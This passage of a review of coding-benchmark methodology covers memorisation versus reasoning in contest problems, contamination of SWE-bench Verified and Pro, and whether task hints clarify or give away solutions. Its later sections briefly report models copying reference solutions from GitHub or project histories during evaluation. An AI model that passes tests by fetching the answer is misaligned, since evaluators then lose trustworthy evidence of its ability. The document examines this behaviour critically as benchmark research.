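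Each model also had only one run per condition, so the results don't show how much its score would vary between runs. Ficek and colleagues reran the standard version of their system on the IOI 2026 problems after the contest, and its scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The lowest score would have put it just behind the top human contestant. *ScienceArena* (2026), which tests models on science olympiads, finds that the error ranges of models ranked next to each other overlap substantially, even though those ranges exclude variation between runs. Hadhoud and colleagues likewise say that their results are not "a definitive ranking".

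## Whether models solve problems or recall solutions

A model can rank first when tested without help because it finds more algorithms than other models or because its training data contained more of the answers. Organisers publish editorials and contestants post accepted programs, and both can end up in training data. Editorials help distinguish these explanations, but only for some problems.

### Recall, adaptation and solving

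Suppose researchers could delete material from a model's training data, retrain it, and test it again on a problem it had passed. The result would show how it had passed:

- **Recall:** the model fails once all solutions to that problem are gone.
- **Adaptation:** it still passes, but fails once the solutions to closely similar problems are gone too.
- **Solving:** it passes even then, using the problem statement and general techniques such as dynamic programming.

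How much work it takes to adapt a known solution depends on how similar the two problems are. If they differ only in their story, adapting the solution is hardly different from recall. If they share only a standard technique, the model still has to work out most of the solution, and human contestants who notice such a connection still get full credit.

A model can recall a solution without repeating it word for word. Maveli and colleagues count it as retrieval when a model reconstructs a well-known algorithm in a form it has never seen, such as another programming language. They cite a 2024 study by Riddell and colleagues, which found near-verbatim copies of only 3.6% to 20.8% of reference solutions in common training collections. A search for copies therefore misses some of what a model could recall.

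Retraining a large model for every problem would cost far too much, so researchers use indirect tests.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions for four tests. "Old" problems were published before the model's training data ended and are as difficult as the new ones.

| Test | Recall | Adaptation | Solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided score on old and new problems | Much lower on new ones | Lower on new ones that resemble nothing older | About the same |
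| Gain from a gold editorial | Small on old problems, large on new ones | Large where no similar problem exists | Depends on difficulty, not age |
| Problem changed, wording mostly kept | Submits the old solution and fails | Copes with small changes but not with a new main idea | Does as well as on other problems of that difficulty |
| Deliberately wrong editorial | Can reject it on old problems only | Can reject it where a similar problem suggests the right method | Can reject it on old and new problems alike |

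The seating problem from the first section shows how the third test works. In the original, a student can move only into an empty seat directly beside them, so the students' order never changes. Suppose the statement instead lets a student move into any empty seat. The order no longer matters, and if at least one seat is empty, the answer is YES whenever there are at least as many arts students as computing students. For the second sample, AAA.CCAC, the correct answer changes from NO to YES, but a model that recalls the published recurrence will still print NO.

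For the fourth test, an evaluator could keep the original problem and supply an editorial that says to count the students of each type. The second sample contradicts this advice, so a model can catch the mistake by checking the editorial against the samples. A model that remembers the real solution can also reject the advice, so the test needs new problems as well as old ones. The prompt must also allow the model to disagree with the editorial. If it tells the model to follow the editorial exactly, as in the experiment by Hadhoud and colleagues, a failure may only mean that the model followed instructions.

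### What the gain from an editorial can show

An editorial, which explains a problem's solution in words, does little to help a model that can already recall the solution. If such a model still fails, the fault is probably in its code, which an editorial does little to fix. A large gain from editorials therefore suggests that the model could not recall the solutions to many of the problems it failed without them.

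A simple model makes this more precise. Let a be the share of problems for which the model reaches a correct method unaided, whether from memory or by reasoning, and let c be the chance that it turns a correct method into an accepted program. If the gold editorial always supplies the method, then

unaided score = a × c

gold score = c

and so a = unaided score / gold score. On the 83 problems used by Hadhoud and colleagues, a is 56/69, or 81%, for GPT-5 and 14/40, or 35%, for Claude Sonnet 4. By this estimate, Claude Sonnet 4 could neither remember nor work out a method for about two thirds of the problems.

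These figures are rough. Problems with hard-to-find methods are probably also harder to code, which inflates the ratio, but editorials sometimes help with the coding too, which lowers it.

The ratio also doesn't show whether a model recalled its methods or worked them out. A model that remembers the solutions to 50 of 100 problems and a model that works out 50 for itself can both score 50% unaided and 80% with editorials. The gain is evidence about the problems a model failed unaided, so it doesn't show whether the model recalled solutions to the ones it passed.

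The choice of problems can make recall less likely. The editorials for the 34 university problems were private, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the official explanations, though students may have posted their own solutions.

### Old problems against new ones

The most common test compares a model's scores on problems published before and after its training data ends. Shi and colleagues tried this in 2024 with 36 USACO problems newer than the training data of their five models, and every model scored zero.

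Most of these zeros are weak evidence of recall, because most of the models had scored so low on the main set of 307 problems that a zero was unsurprising. If the new problems were no harder than the old ones and each model had one attempt at each, GPT-3.5 would have scored zero about 81% of the time and Claude 3 Sonnet about 39% of the time. Only GPT-4's zero is unusual, with a chance of about 4%.

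Even GPT-4's near-zero score on the 36 newer problems can be explained without assuming that it recalled solutions to older ones. Nearly all the problems it solved on the main set were bronze level, so it would also score near zero on a sample with few bronze problems. Shi and colleagues note that USACO problems get harder every year and that 36 is a small sample. They list the presence of older problems in the training data as one of several possible causes.

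*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) compares programming languages to try to separate the age of tasks from their difficulty. In Java, GPT-4o's pass@1 was 52.0% on tasks from before its cutoff date and 32.8% on later ones. Its Scala score dropped too, from 35.8% to 21.6%, but its scores stayed flat in OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in training data. If the later tasks were simply harder, scores should have fallen in all four languages. However, the OCaml and Haskell scores were low from the start, so they had less room to fall.

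*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) tests models on LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to April 2025. As a control, it uses newer models whose training data ends after the last problem, so a fall in their scores on later problems suggests that those problems are harder. DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 5.1 percentage points higher on problems from before its cutoff than on later ones, with a margin of error from −1.3 to 11.5 points. The gap was larger when the problems were split at either of two arbitrary dates in spring 2024 than at the model's actual cutoff in July, so the paper does not claim to have detected leakage.

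*InteractBench* (2026) also found no sudden drop. It plots the average score on all problems from a given year onwards for six model configurations, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the curves change gradually. This makes a sharp effect at one date unlikely, but each average includes all the later years, so the method could easily hide a modest one.

*Test of Time* (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to rewrite LiveCodeBench problems without changing the solution code. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had scored clearly lower on original problems published after their training cutoffs, but this drop disappeared on the rewritten versions. A benchmark whose questions are written by a language model may therefore show no drop in scores after the cutoff, even if its source material was in the training data.

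### Changing the words or changing the problem

The rewriting experiment raises the question of how much a model depends on familiar wording. If researchers reword a task without changing its logic, a model should score the same if it solves the task and lower if it recalls a solution.

*RepoReasoner* (2026) tests this with code from software projects. Models predict the output of the original code and of a logically identical rewrite with different inputs and outputs. Pass@1 fell from 50.8% on the original to 42.0% on the rewrite for Qwen-2.5-14B, and from 46.8% to 43.8% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Familiarity with the original code helped both models, but most of their correct answers did not depend on it.

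*Learned or Memorized?* (2026) measures how much a model's results change after small alterations to the prompt. Most models' results were fairly stable on most code-generation benchmarks. They were less stable on MBPP, a widely used set of basic Python exercises, which may mean the models had memorised some of it. The paper notes that gaps in a model's knowledge can also make its results unstable.

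Changing a problem so that it needs a different solution is a harder test. *AlgoBench* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) started with 300 contest problems and altered each one so that its original solution fails. For example, a program can find the sum of any stretch of a list by storing running totals. If the altered problem lets the numbers change, the program would have to recompute many totals after each change, so it needs a segment tree instead. The researchers checked every new solution against a slow but reliable program and accepted 598 of 1,212 altered problems.

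Recent models did much worse on the altered problems. On 52 problems each, GPT-5.4 fell from 92.3% to 55.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 86.5% to 56.5%.

Much of the drop may be due to the altered problems being harder, rather than to models recalling solutions to the originals. The altered problems usually require a more advanced algorithm, and their limits on input size are higher by a factor of thousands on average. The old and new statements also share only a little under half their vocabulary. A fairer comparison would use unrelated new problems that are as hard as the altered ones.

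The programs themselves are more informative. Song and colleagues classified 400 of GPT-4o's failures by hand and found that 42.3% used the old problem's algorithm, 21.8% were too slow and only 9.0% were ordinary coding bugs. For the newer models, automatic checks found the old algorithm in 19.2% of GPT-5.4's failures and 12.8% of Claude Opus 4.5's. Since GPT-5.4 failed 44.2% of the time, failures that used the old algorithm make up only about 8.5% of its attempts, far less than its 36.5-point drop.

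The figures for the older models are less reliable. The automatic checks put GPT-4o's reuse of old algorithms at 19.7% in one table and 40.0% in another. Some results come from a pilot with 11 problems, in which GPT-4o did equally well on the original and altered versions.

Song and colleagues also split GPT-4o's results by the age of the original problem:

| Year of original problem | Original version | Altered version | Gap |
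|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 82.4% | 44.2% | 38.2 points |
| 2024 | 63.8% | 40.7% | 23.1 points |

They interpret the gap as a measure of memorisation, but GPT-4o's training data originally ended in October 2023, so the model can't have memorised most of the 2024 problems. Much of the 23.1-point gap for that year must have another cause, probably the difficulty of the altered versions. The extra 15.1 points for 2020 are better evidence of recall, because they depend on the original problem's age.

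### Help that points the wrong way

Song and colleagues also gave models the original problem alongside the altered one. Like a wrong editorial, the original problem points to an algorithm that no longer works, but it also contains useful information. They conclude that seeing it can anchor a model to the old solution. They report reuse of that solution as a share of failures, but adding the original problem also reduced the number of failures, so the last column of the table converts their figure to a share of all attempts.

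| Model | Pass@1 without → with the original | Old algorithm, share of failures | Old algorithm, share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.8% → 70.7% | 19.2% → 27.5% | 8.5% → 8.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56.5% → 72.1% | 12.8% → 17.7% | 5.6% → 4.9% |
| GPT-4o | 50.0% → 63.6% | 19.7% → 18.2% | 9.9% → 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% → 63.6% | 3.6% → 30.0% | 2.0% → 10.9% |

By this measure, only Gemini 2.5 Flash fell into the trap more often. The two newest models used the old algorithm about as often as before and solved many more problems, which suggests they could use a related problem without copying it. The scores of 63.6% equal 7 out of 11, so they probably come from the small pilot.

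The editorials that models wrote for themselves offer a little more evidence. None of the seven incorrect editorials by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 led to an accepted program. If the models had remembered the right solutions, they would presumably have put them in the editorials. But the models made these mistakes themselves, so the results don't show how often a model would spot an error planted by someone else.

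### Whether a short hint can cue a memory

A model can have memorized a solution and still fail to recall it when given the problem statement. A short hint, such as an algorithm's name or a contest title, might then help by triggering this recall rather than by providing new information. If so, the hint should help more on old problems than on equally difficult new ones.

Li and colleagues' experiment fits this prediction. Giving GPT-3.5 the algorithm's name did not help it on problems newer than its training data, where it had no memorized solution for the name to cue. But they didn't test the same hints on old problems, and a name may be too vague to help with either old or new ones.

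Shi and colleagues considered whether showing models similar solved problems helped by prompting them to recall memorized solutions. They removed the solutions and left only the problem statements, reasoning that a statement should be enough to prompt a memory. With the statements alone, the models kept just 3.18% of the best performance. The programs the models wrote when given full solutions did not overlap significantly with the published ones.

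The 3.18% figure is ambiguous. If it is a share of GPT-4's 14.3% score with similar problems, GPT-4 scored under 0.5%, far below the 8.7% it scored with no help. If it is a share of the gain, GPT-4 scored about 8.9%. Either way, the statements gave almost no benefit. The experiment doesn't rule out every kind of cue, because a solution that describes an algorithm might prompt more recall than a statement does.

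Cues can also lower performance. *The Imitation Game* (2026) finds that the harder a Codeforces problem is, the more often models try to recall the source problem or reconstruct its code instead of reasoning about the answer. Retelling the problems as everyday stories slightly lowered performance on those rated below 1,200 but raised it substantially on those rated above 2,000. A familiar format may therefore prompt a model to recall something that doesn't help.

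### Memorised fixes in SWE-bench Verified

The clearest evidence of a cued memory comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, the model gets a bug report or feature request along with the project's code, and has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. The reference solution is the change the project's developers made, which is public.

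For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), researchers had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the reference solution and 15 turns to elicit details from each model. Another model then checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

All three models reproduced the developers' fix or exact details of the task description in some cases. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to give both the fix and details of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. OpenAI gives no overall rate, so the results don't show how common this memorisation was.

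A model that can recite a fix when questioned may not have relied on it in an ordinary attempt. Details that nobody could work out are better evidence. In one task, the hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning during the task said that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the project, which matches the release notes for 4.1. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI considered them almost impossible.

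Such tasks are fairly common. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. The tests required particular implementation details in 35.5% of the reviewed tasks and checked for features that the description didn't mention in 18.8%. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If all of them are impossible without inside knowledge, a model that lacks it can't score above about 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

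OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation and no fix copied in full. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken. Memorisation can also help less than expected. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had models build 186 complete projects from specifications and looked for runs of 12 code tokens that also appear in the original projects. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 had the most overlap, but even substantial overlap did not come close to guaranteeing success.

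### From LiveCodeBench Pro to unseen contests

In June 2025, *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) made the strongest case against the models' reasoning. The researchers collected 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI, saving each one before solutions or editorials appeared online. The best model, o4-mini-high, solved 83.1% of the easy problems and 53.5% of the medium ones. Every model scored 0% on the hard problems, which have Codeforces ratings above 3,000 and which more than 99.9% of human participants fail to solve.

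Olympiad medallists also labelled the problems by what solving them requires. Some require knowing a standard technique, and others require noticing something new. In one problem that requires noticing something new, two players take turns repainting a row of red and blue cells. A contestant has to work out small cases and notice that the results eventually repeat every 34 cells. The program then takes about 20 lines.

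Models did well when they could assemble familiar templates and badly when they had to make an observation about the problem. Zheng and colleagues concluded that precise coding and outside tools, rather than better reasoning, explained most of the high scores reported elsewhere. Their account describes models adapting familiar templates, but they inferred this from the types of problem and did not test the models' memories directly.

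The scores that supported this verdict are out of date. *FAIR* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 5.9% on the hard problems a few months later. In 2026, Ficek and colleagues measured an overall pass@1 of 83.8% on LiveCodeBench Pro for GLM 5.2, a downloadable model. They don't break this score down by difficulty, and the original 584 problems had been public for over a year, so recall may account for part of the rise.

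The NVIDIA system at the IOI and OpenAI's system at the AtCoder World Tour Finals both faced new problems, so recalling published solutions can't explain their 2026 results. According to The Decoder, a leading competitive programmer described AtCoder's problems as very heavy on thinking and relatively easy to code, the kind that models had handled worst a year earlier. OpenAI sponsored the event, but human finalists faced the same problems. OpenAI's system also spent hours on failed attempts at the two hardest problems, which looks more like searching for a method than recalling one.

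These systems may still have adapted solutions to older problems. Ficek and colleagues further trained a small model on 22,000 past contest problems, after removing any that appeared in their tests. Its pass@1 on LiveCodeBench Pro rose from 17.6% to 71.6%. The gain therefore came from what the model learned on other problems, much as a human contestant improves with practice.

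## Hints in larger software tasks: clarification or spoiler

Contest problems specify their input and output exactly, so a hint can only be about the solution. Tasks from real software projects are often specified less completely. The description may leave out a detail that the tests check, and a model then needs a hint to have a fair chance. Benchmark builders usually take the missing detail from the reference solution, so the hint can give away much more than that detail.

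### How a correct program can fail

Repository tasks follow the pattern of SWE-bench Verified, in which a model changes a project's code to resolve an issue (a bug report or feature request) and hidden tests check the result. Some of these tests fail on the original code and pass once the issue is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, and check that the change has broken nothing else.

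The project's developers wrote the tests for their own fix, so the tests can depend on choices specific to that fix. OpenAI gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for the tool's diagrams to show the types that programmers write in their code. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. The name does not appear in the issue, so a model can get the diagrams right and still fail with an import error.

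A task description can also leave out a whole behaviour. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the developers had fixed three issues with one change. The task description covers one of the three, but the tests check all of them. Models often fixed the issue described and failed the tests for the other two.

A hint could make either task fair. It is a clarification if it gives something the tests require but a correct solver could not have inferred from the description and the code, and a spoiler if it gives something the solver was meant to work out. In the pylint task, the name `get_annotation` is a clarification, while an explanation of how the function finds a variable's type would be a spoiler.

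### Solutions in the issue itself

People who report bugs sometimes suggest a fix, so some issues contain spoilers that no benchmark builder added. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined 251 successful fixes by GPT-4 on the original SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks. For 82 of them (33%), the issue or the comments below it contained the solution. In one SymPy issue, the reporter had pasted the exact code needed.

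Another 78 fixes were wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place, and passed only because the tests were weak. That left 91 sound fixes, or 3.97% of the tasks, compared with 12.47% on the public leaderboard.

The lower figure probably understates what GPT-4 could do, because all 82 tasks with leaked solutions are counted as failures and GPT-4 might have solved some of them without the leak. Aleithan and colleagues say that models receive the comments as well as the issue, while OpenAI describes the benchmark as giving only the issue text. If OpenAI's description is right, GPT-4 never saw the solutions that appeared only in comments.

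*Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) gives further evidence that suggested fixes matter. Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues labelled the contents of 441 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified and had three models attempt each one three times. Suggested fixes, whether written as code or in words, had the strongest association with success of any kind of information in the reports.

Bruno and colleagues then took 65 reports that contained every kind of information and removed one kind at a time. Removing the steps to reproduce the bug made no significant difference. Removing the suggested fix significantly reduced success, and removing it along with clues about the bug's location reduced success most. Suggested fixes belong in a test of how well a model handles bug reports as people write them, but they are spoilers if the test is whether the model can find a fix.

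Even a report with no suggested fix tells a model a lot. In Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-sweep*, models receive a project containing many known bugs and no information about any of them. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7% of 4,068 bugs. On a subset of 684 bugs, Lieret and colleagues added information:

| Information supplied | Bugs fixed by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Names of the files to change | 11.0% |
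| Files and line numbers to change | 19.2% |
| Text of the original issues | 75.3% |

The issue text helped far more than the exact location, probably because it describes what is wrong. It also identifies which bugs count towards the score, whereas a model without it may fix real bugs that nobody had listed. The issue is the task in SWE-bench, but the same text would be a very large spoiler in a test of finding bugs.

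### SWE-bench Pro's requirements

To remove the guesswork, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had people rewrite the descriptions of the 1,865 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro*, 731 of which are public. Each task has a problem statement and a list of requirements based on the tests. Where necessary, it also has an "interface" that gives the names, locations and inputs of new functions.

Deng and colleagues say that the requirements "never include specific code implementation and don't leak solutions". Their example, from the online library catalogue Open Library, shows that this is hard to achieve. The task is to use Google Books as a backup source of book information. Some requirements clarify details that a solver could hardly guess, such as the name `stage_from_google_books` and the rule that the backup runs only when a request sets two particular options.

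Another requirement specifies an existing file and the function that should replace its Amazon-only code. A solver could find that code by searching the project for uses of Amazon, and finding the places to change is normally part of the work.

Without the requirements and interface, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests rejecting valid solutions. That must explain some of it, but the models also lost guidance about the solution, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

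### Why OpenAI withdrew its recommendation

By July 2026, OpenAI had audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrawn its support, about five months after recommending it as a less contaminated test. The best score on the benchmark's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the total) to be broken. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 (34.1% of the total) were judged broken.

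The faults were of four main kinds:

- tests that require one particular implementation
- descriptions that omit something the tests check
- tests that let incomplete solutions pass
- descriptions that point to the wrong behaviour

The requirements and interface were supposed to solve the first two problems. None of the four covers descriptions that give away too much, so the audit doesn't show how common spoilers are.

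According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, a source of help outside the task descriptions.

### Repairing the descriptions

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026) presents a repaired version of the public tasks. The engineers who made the repairs followed a rule close to the distinction between clarification and spoiler. If the hidden tests check a behaviour that the reference solution adds, the description must state that behaviour, but it must not say how the reference solution produces it.

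One repair concerned vuls, a security scanner. When the scanner can't read a Mac application's name, it has to use the name of the application's folder. The tests require "Sample", but the description didn't mention removing the ending, so models that followed it returned "Sample.app". Once the description included this detail, all five systems in the comparison solved the task, which none had solved before.

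The original description of a repair to the email program Tutanota specified which block of code to change inside a particular function. The new one specifies only which error the program should report when decryption fails.

Missing requirements were much more common than leaked solutions. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, counting each under its main fault:

| Main fault | Repaired | Removed |
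|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the description doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| The description gives away the solution or test details | 18 | 4 |
| The description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading software or setup | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Leaks were also the most disputed fault. Engineers rejected the audit findings on 45 tasks, and 26 of those findings were about leaked solutions.

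A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a program from each repaired description. Dan and colleagues kept the repair only if that program passed the hidden tests. This check shows that a description contains enough information, but it cannot detect a description that contains too much.

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks and GPT-6 Astra solves 96.9%. Better grading and fairer descriptions account for some of these high scores. Recall from training may also account for some, since the projects and their fixes were public before the developers trained these models. Dan and colleagues cut off internet access during the test. In an earlier run with access, one leading model copied the reference solution from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved 237 of those 351.

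### Which names a hint should reveal

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) looks for the smallest hint that prevents naming failures. It separates two decisions: which identifiers (names of functions, classes, variables and files) to reveal, and how much to say about each one.

For the first decision, the paper proposes a rule called DefUse. It compares the project before and after the developers' change and selects names as follows:

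selected names = (defined in the new code ∩ used in the new tests) ∪ (defined in the new tests ∩ used in the new code)

The symbol ∩ means "and also", and ∪ combines the two groups. In the pylint task, the new code defines `get_annotation` and the new tests use it, so DefUse reveals it. If the developers had also written a helper function that only their own code calls, DefUse would leave it out, because a model can name such a function anything, or do without it, without affecting the test results.

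The paper compares DefUse with three broader rules based on the methods of earlier benchmarks. Two of those benchmarks, Doc2Feat-bench and FEA-Bench, test models on adding features to software projects. The table shows results for 131 SWE-bench Pro tasks, and each hint gives the same details about every name.

| Rule for choosing names | Names per task | GPT 5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M2.5 |
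|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0 | 58.8% | 8.4% | 6.1% |
| DefUse | 1.2 | 69.5% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| Doc2Feat-bench | 4.8 | 70.2% | 19.8% | 16.0% |
| FEA-Bench | 7.7 | 71.8% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 17.2 | 72.5% | 22.1% | 22.1% |

For GPT 5.6 Luna, DefUse gave most of the benefit while revealing very little. It revealed nothing on about half of the tasks, because their tests use no new names.

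The differences between the hints are too small to rank them for this model. Each score comes from one attempt per task. With no hint, Luna solved 77 of the 131 tasks in the first set of results and 85 in a second set, reported in the paper's appendix. That is a difference of eight tasks under the same conditions, while DefUse and the broadest rule differ by only four. The 14-task gain from DefUse is more convincing, though it would be six against the higher baseline.

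The two weaker models gained more from the broader rules. With the SWE-bench Pro rule, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 12 more tasks than with DefUse, and MiniMax M2.5 solved nine more. If DefUse finds every name the tests depend on, the extra names can't have prevented any naming failures. They must then have helped by showing how the developers organised their solution, which makes them spoilers.

This pattern didn't hold everywhere. On FEA-Bench tasks, the broader rules gave these two models no clear advantage over DefUse. On 40 Java tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 3 without hints, 13 with DefUse, and between 12 and 15 with the broader rules.

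DefUse also deals only with names, so it would not supply the text of a result that was missing in the vuls task or the two whole behaviours that were missing in the SymPy task. Most of the 119 missing requirements that Dan and colleagues added were exact values, pieces of text, orderings or function signatures, and only some of these concern names.

### How much to say about each name

For the second decision, *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* proposes a format called Declaration. It gives an identifier's name, its kind, the file it belongs in and whether that file is new. For a function, it also gives the signature, which shows the function's inputs.

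The paper's example is a task from Ansible, a program that sets up and manages computers. The task is to detect a suitable locale, the setting that controls a computer's language and text encoding. The Declaration hint gives the function's signature, `get_best_parsable_locale(module, preferences=None)`, and its location in a new file, `lib/ansible/module_utils/common/locale.py`. This is all the model needs to write a function that the tests can find and call.

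A full hint for the same task is 13 times as long. It also names the command that lists the available locales, the locales to prefer and the error to raise on failure. A competent programmer could work out the command, so naming it is a spoiler. The preferred locales and the type of error are harder to classify. If the tests check them and the issue doesn't mention them, they are as necessary as the function's name.

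The researchers tested several formats on 68 SWE-bench Pro tasks, using DefUse to choose the names. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions after reading the reference solutions.

| Hint | GPT 5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 7 | 2 |
| Names only | 37 | 15 | 7 |
| Declaration | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Declaration and a one-sentence description | 45 | 11 | 11 |
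| Declaration, the sentence and a paragraph on behaviour | 39 | 19 | 16 |

Declaration helped all three models. Names alone did not help Luna, perhaps because a function with the right name in the wrong file still causes an import error. Luna solved 11 fewer tasks when the hint also included descriptions, and the reason for this is much less clear. The longer text may have distracted it, but a difference of this size could also be partly due to chance.

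A second experiment, with DeepSeek V4 Flash on the same 68 tasks, gave a very different result for descriptions:

| Hint | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Names only | 15 |
| Declaration | 20 |
| Names and both descriptions | 29 |
| Declaration and both descriptions | 49 |

The last row covers the same kinds of information as the last row of the previous table, where the same model solved 19 tasks. According to the paper, the two experiments presented the descriptions differently and their scores shouldn't be compared directly. The gap of 30 tasks makes it hard to say how much the descriptions help, because either the layout of a hint matters a great deal or something else differed between the experiments.

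### Measuring how much a hint gives away

A higher score can't show whether a hint clarified the task or spoiled it, because both kinds of hint raise scores. The researchers therefore had GPT 5.6 Luna judge each part of the hints for 160 identifiers. It gave three ratings from 0 to 3:

- **Necessity** is 0 if the issue already states the detail, 1 if a programmer could find it in the code, 2 if the project's conventions suggest it, and 3 if the developers chose it freely.
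- **Disclosure** is 0 for names and locations, 1 for what the code should do, 2 for how it does it, and 3 for something close to the code itself.
- **Guidance** is 0 for a plain fact and rises to 3 for an instruction the model can simply follow.

The margin is the necessity rating minus the higher of the other two ratings, so a high margin suggests a clarification and a low one suggests a spoiler.

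| Part of the hint | Necessity | Disclosure | Guidance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 2.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.45 |
| Name | 1.88 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 1.76 |
| File location | 1.19 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| One-sentence description | 1.19 | 1.09 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Paragraph on behaviour | 1.82 | 1.81 | 1.68 | −0.13 |

The judge rated the paragraphs almost as necessary as the names, but also as disclosing much of the solution. A paragraph can contain both a requirement the tests enforce and a method the model should have found itself. Dropping all the paragraphs, as Declaration does, removes the clarifications along with the spoilers. Dan and colleagues' rule suits such cases better because engineers apply it to each statement separately.

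The zero ratings for signatures and names are weaker evidence than they look, because the judge's instructions define names, locations and ways of calling a function as revealing nothing. These parts were bound to score at or near zero. In the Ansible example, the signature does reveal that the solution chooses the "best" locale and lets other code supply preferences, which is a small part of the design, even if the tests make it necessary.

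The judge was also inconsistent about descriptions. Its three ratings of each item all agreed for 94% of signatures but only 41% to 42% of descriptions. The descriptions were written by Claude Haiku 4.5 in the style of SWE-bench Pro, so the findings don't show how much the benchmark's own human-written requirements give away.

### When the hint defines the task

In some tests, hints are meant to explain the solution. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) uses a public competition to train GPT-2, a small language model, to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight processors. Between June 2024 and May 2025, competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3.

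Each of the benchmark's 19 tasks starts from one record-holding program, and the tested model has to match the improvement made by the next record-holder. Zhao and colleagues provided three hints for each task: pseudocode, a description in ordinary text and a "mini-paper" in the style of a research article. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the hints, and people checked and corrected them.

The score is the fraction of the speedup that the tested model recovers:

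fraction recovered = (old record's time − model's time) / (old record's time − new record's time)

If the old record is 10 minutes, the new one is 8, and the model's program takes 9, the model has recovered (10 − 9) / (10 − 8), or half the speedup.

The four models worked with five search methods, each of which let them write and run many programs for each task. Without hints, no combination of model and method recovered more than 20% of the speedup on average. The table shows the average fraction recovered with hints under the most successful method, which keeps improving the best programs and repairing broken ones.

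| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Text | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Mini-paper | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Pseudocode and text | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| All three | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Pseudocode, the hint closest to code, was clearly the best single hint for o3-mini. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with one hint than with none, apparently because it tried complicated changes and produced faulty programs. It did much better with all three. No model recovered half of the speedup under this method, even with all three hints, which described the exact changes to make. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

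Extra documentation didn't help either. One record depends on FlexAttention, a programming tool that may have been too new to appear in the training data of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. With a guide to the tool that included examples, which seems like a fair clarification, the fraction recovered fell from 0.09 to 0.07 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.10 to 0.06 for o3-mini.

Zhao and colleagues treat the test with hints and the test without them as separate tasks. A model given hints has to reproduce a known improvement, so the hint is the task description and can't be a spoiler. Any of the three hints would spoil the other test, in which the model has to find an improvement of its own.

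### Details that are hard to classify

Many useful hints give a model information that it could find on its own but that the evaluator isn't trying to test. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, studied models that write short programs to use tools such as a calendar or a billing system. Some of the models received a note describing the format of each tool's results, such as whether the tool returns a list or a single record.

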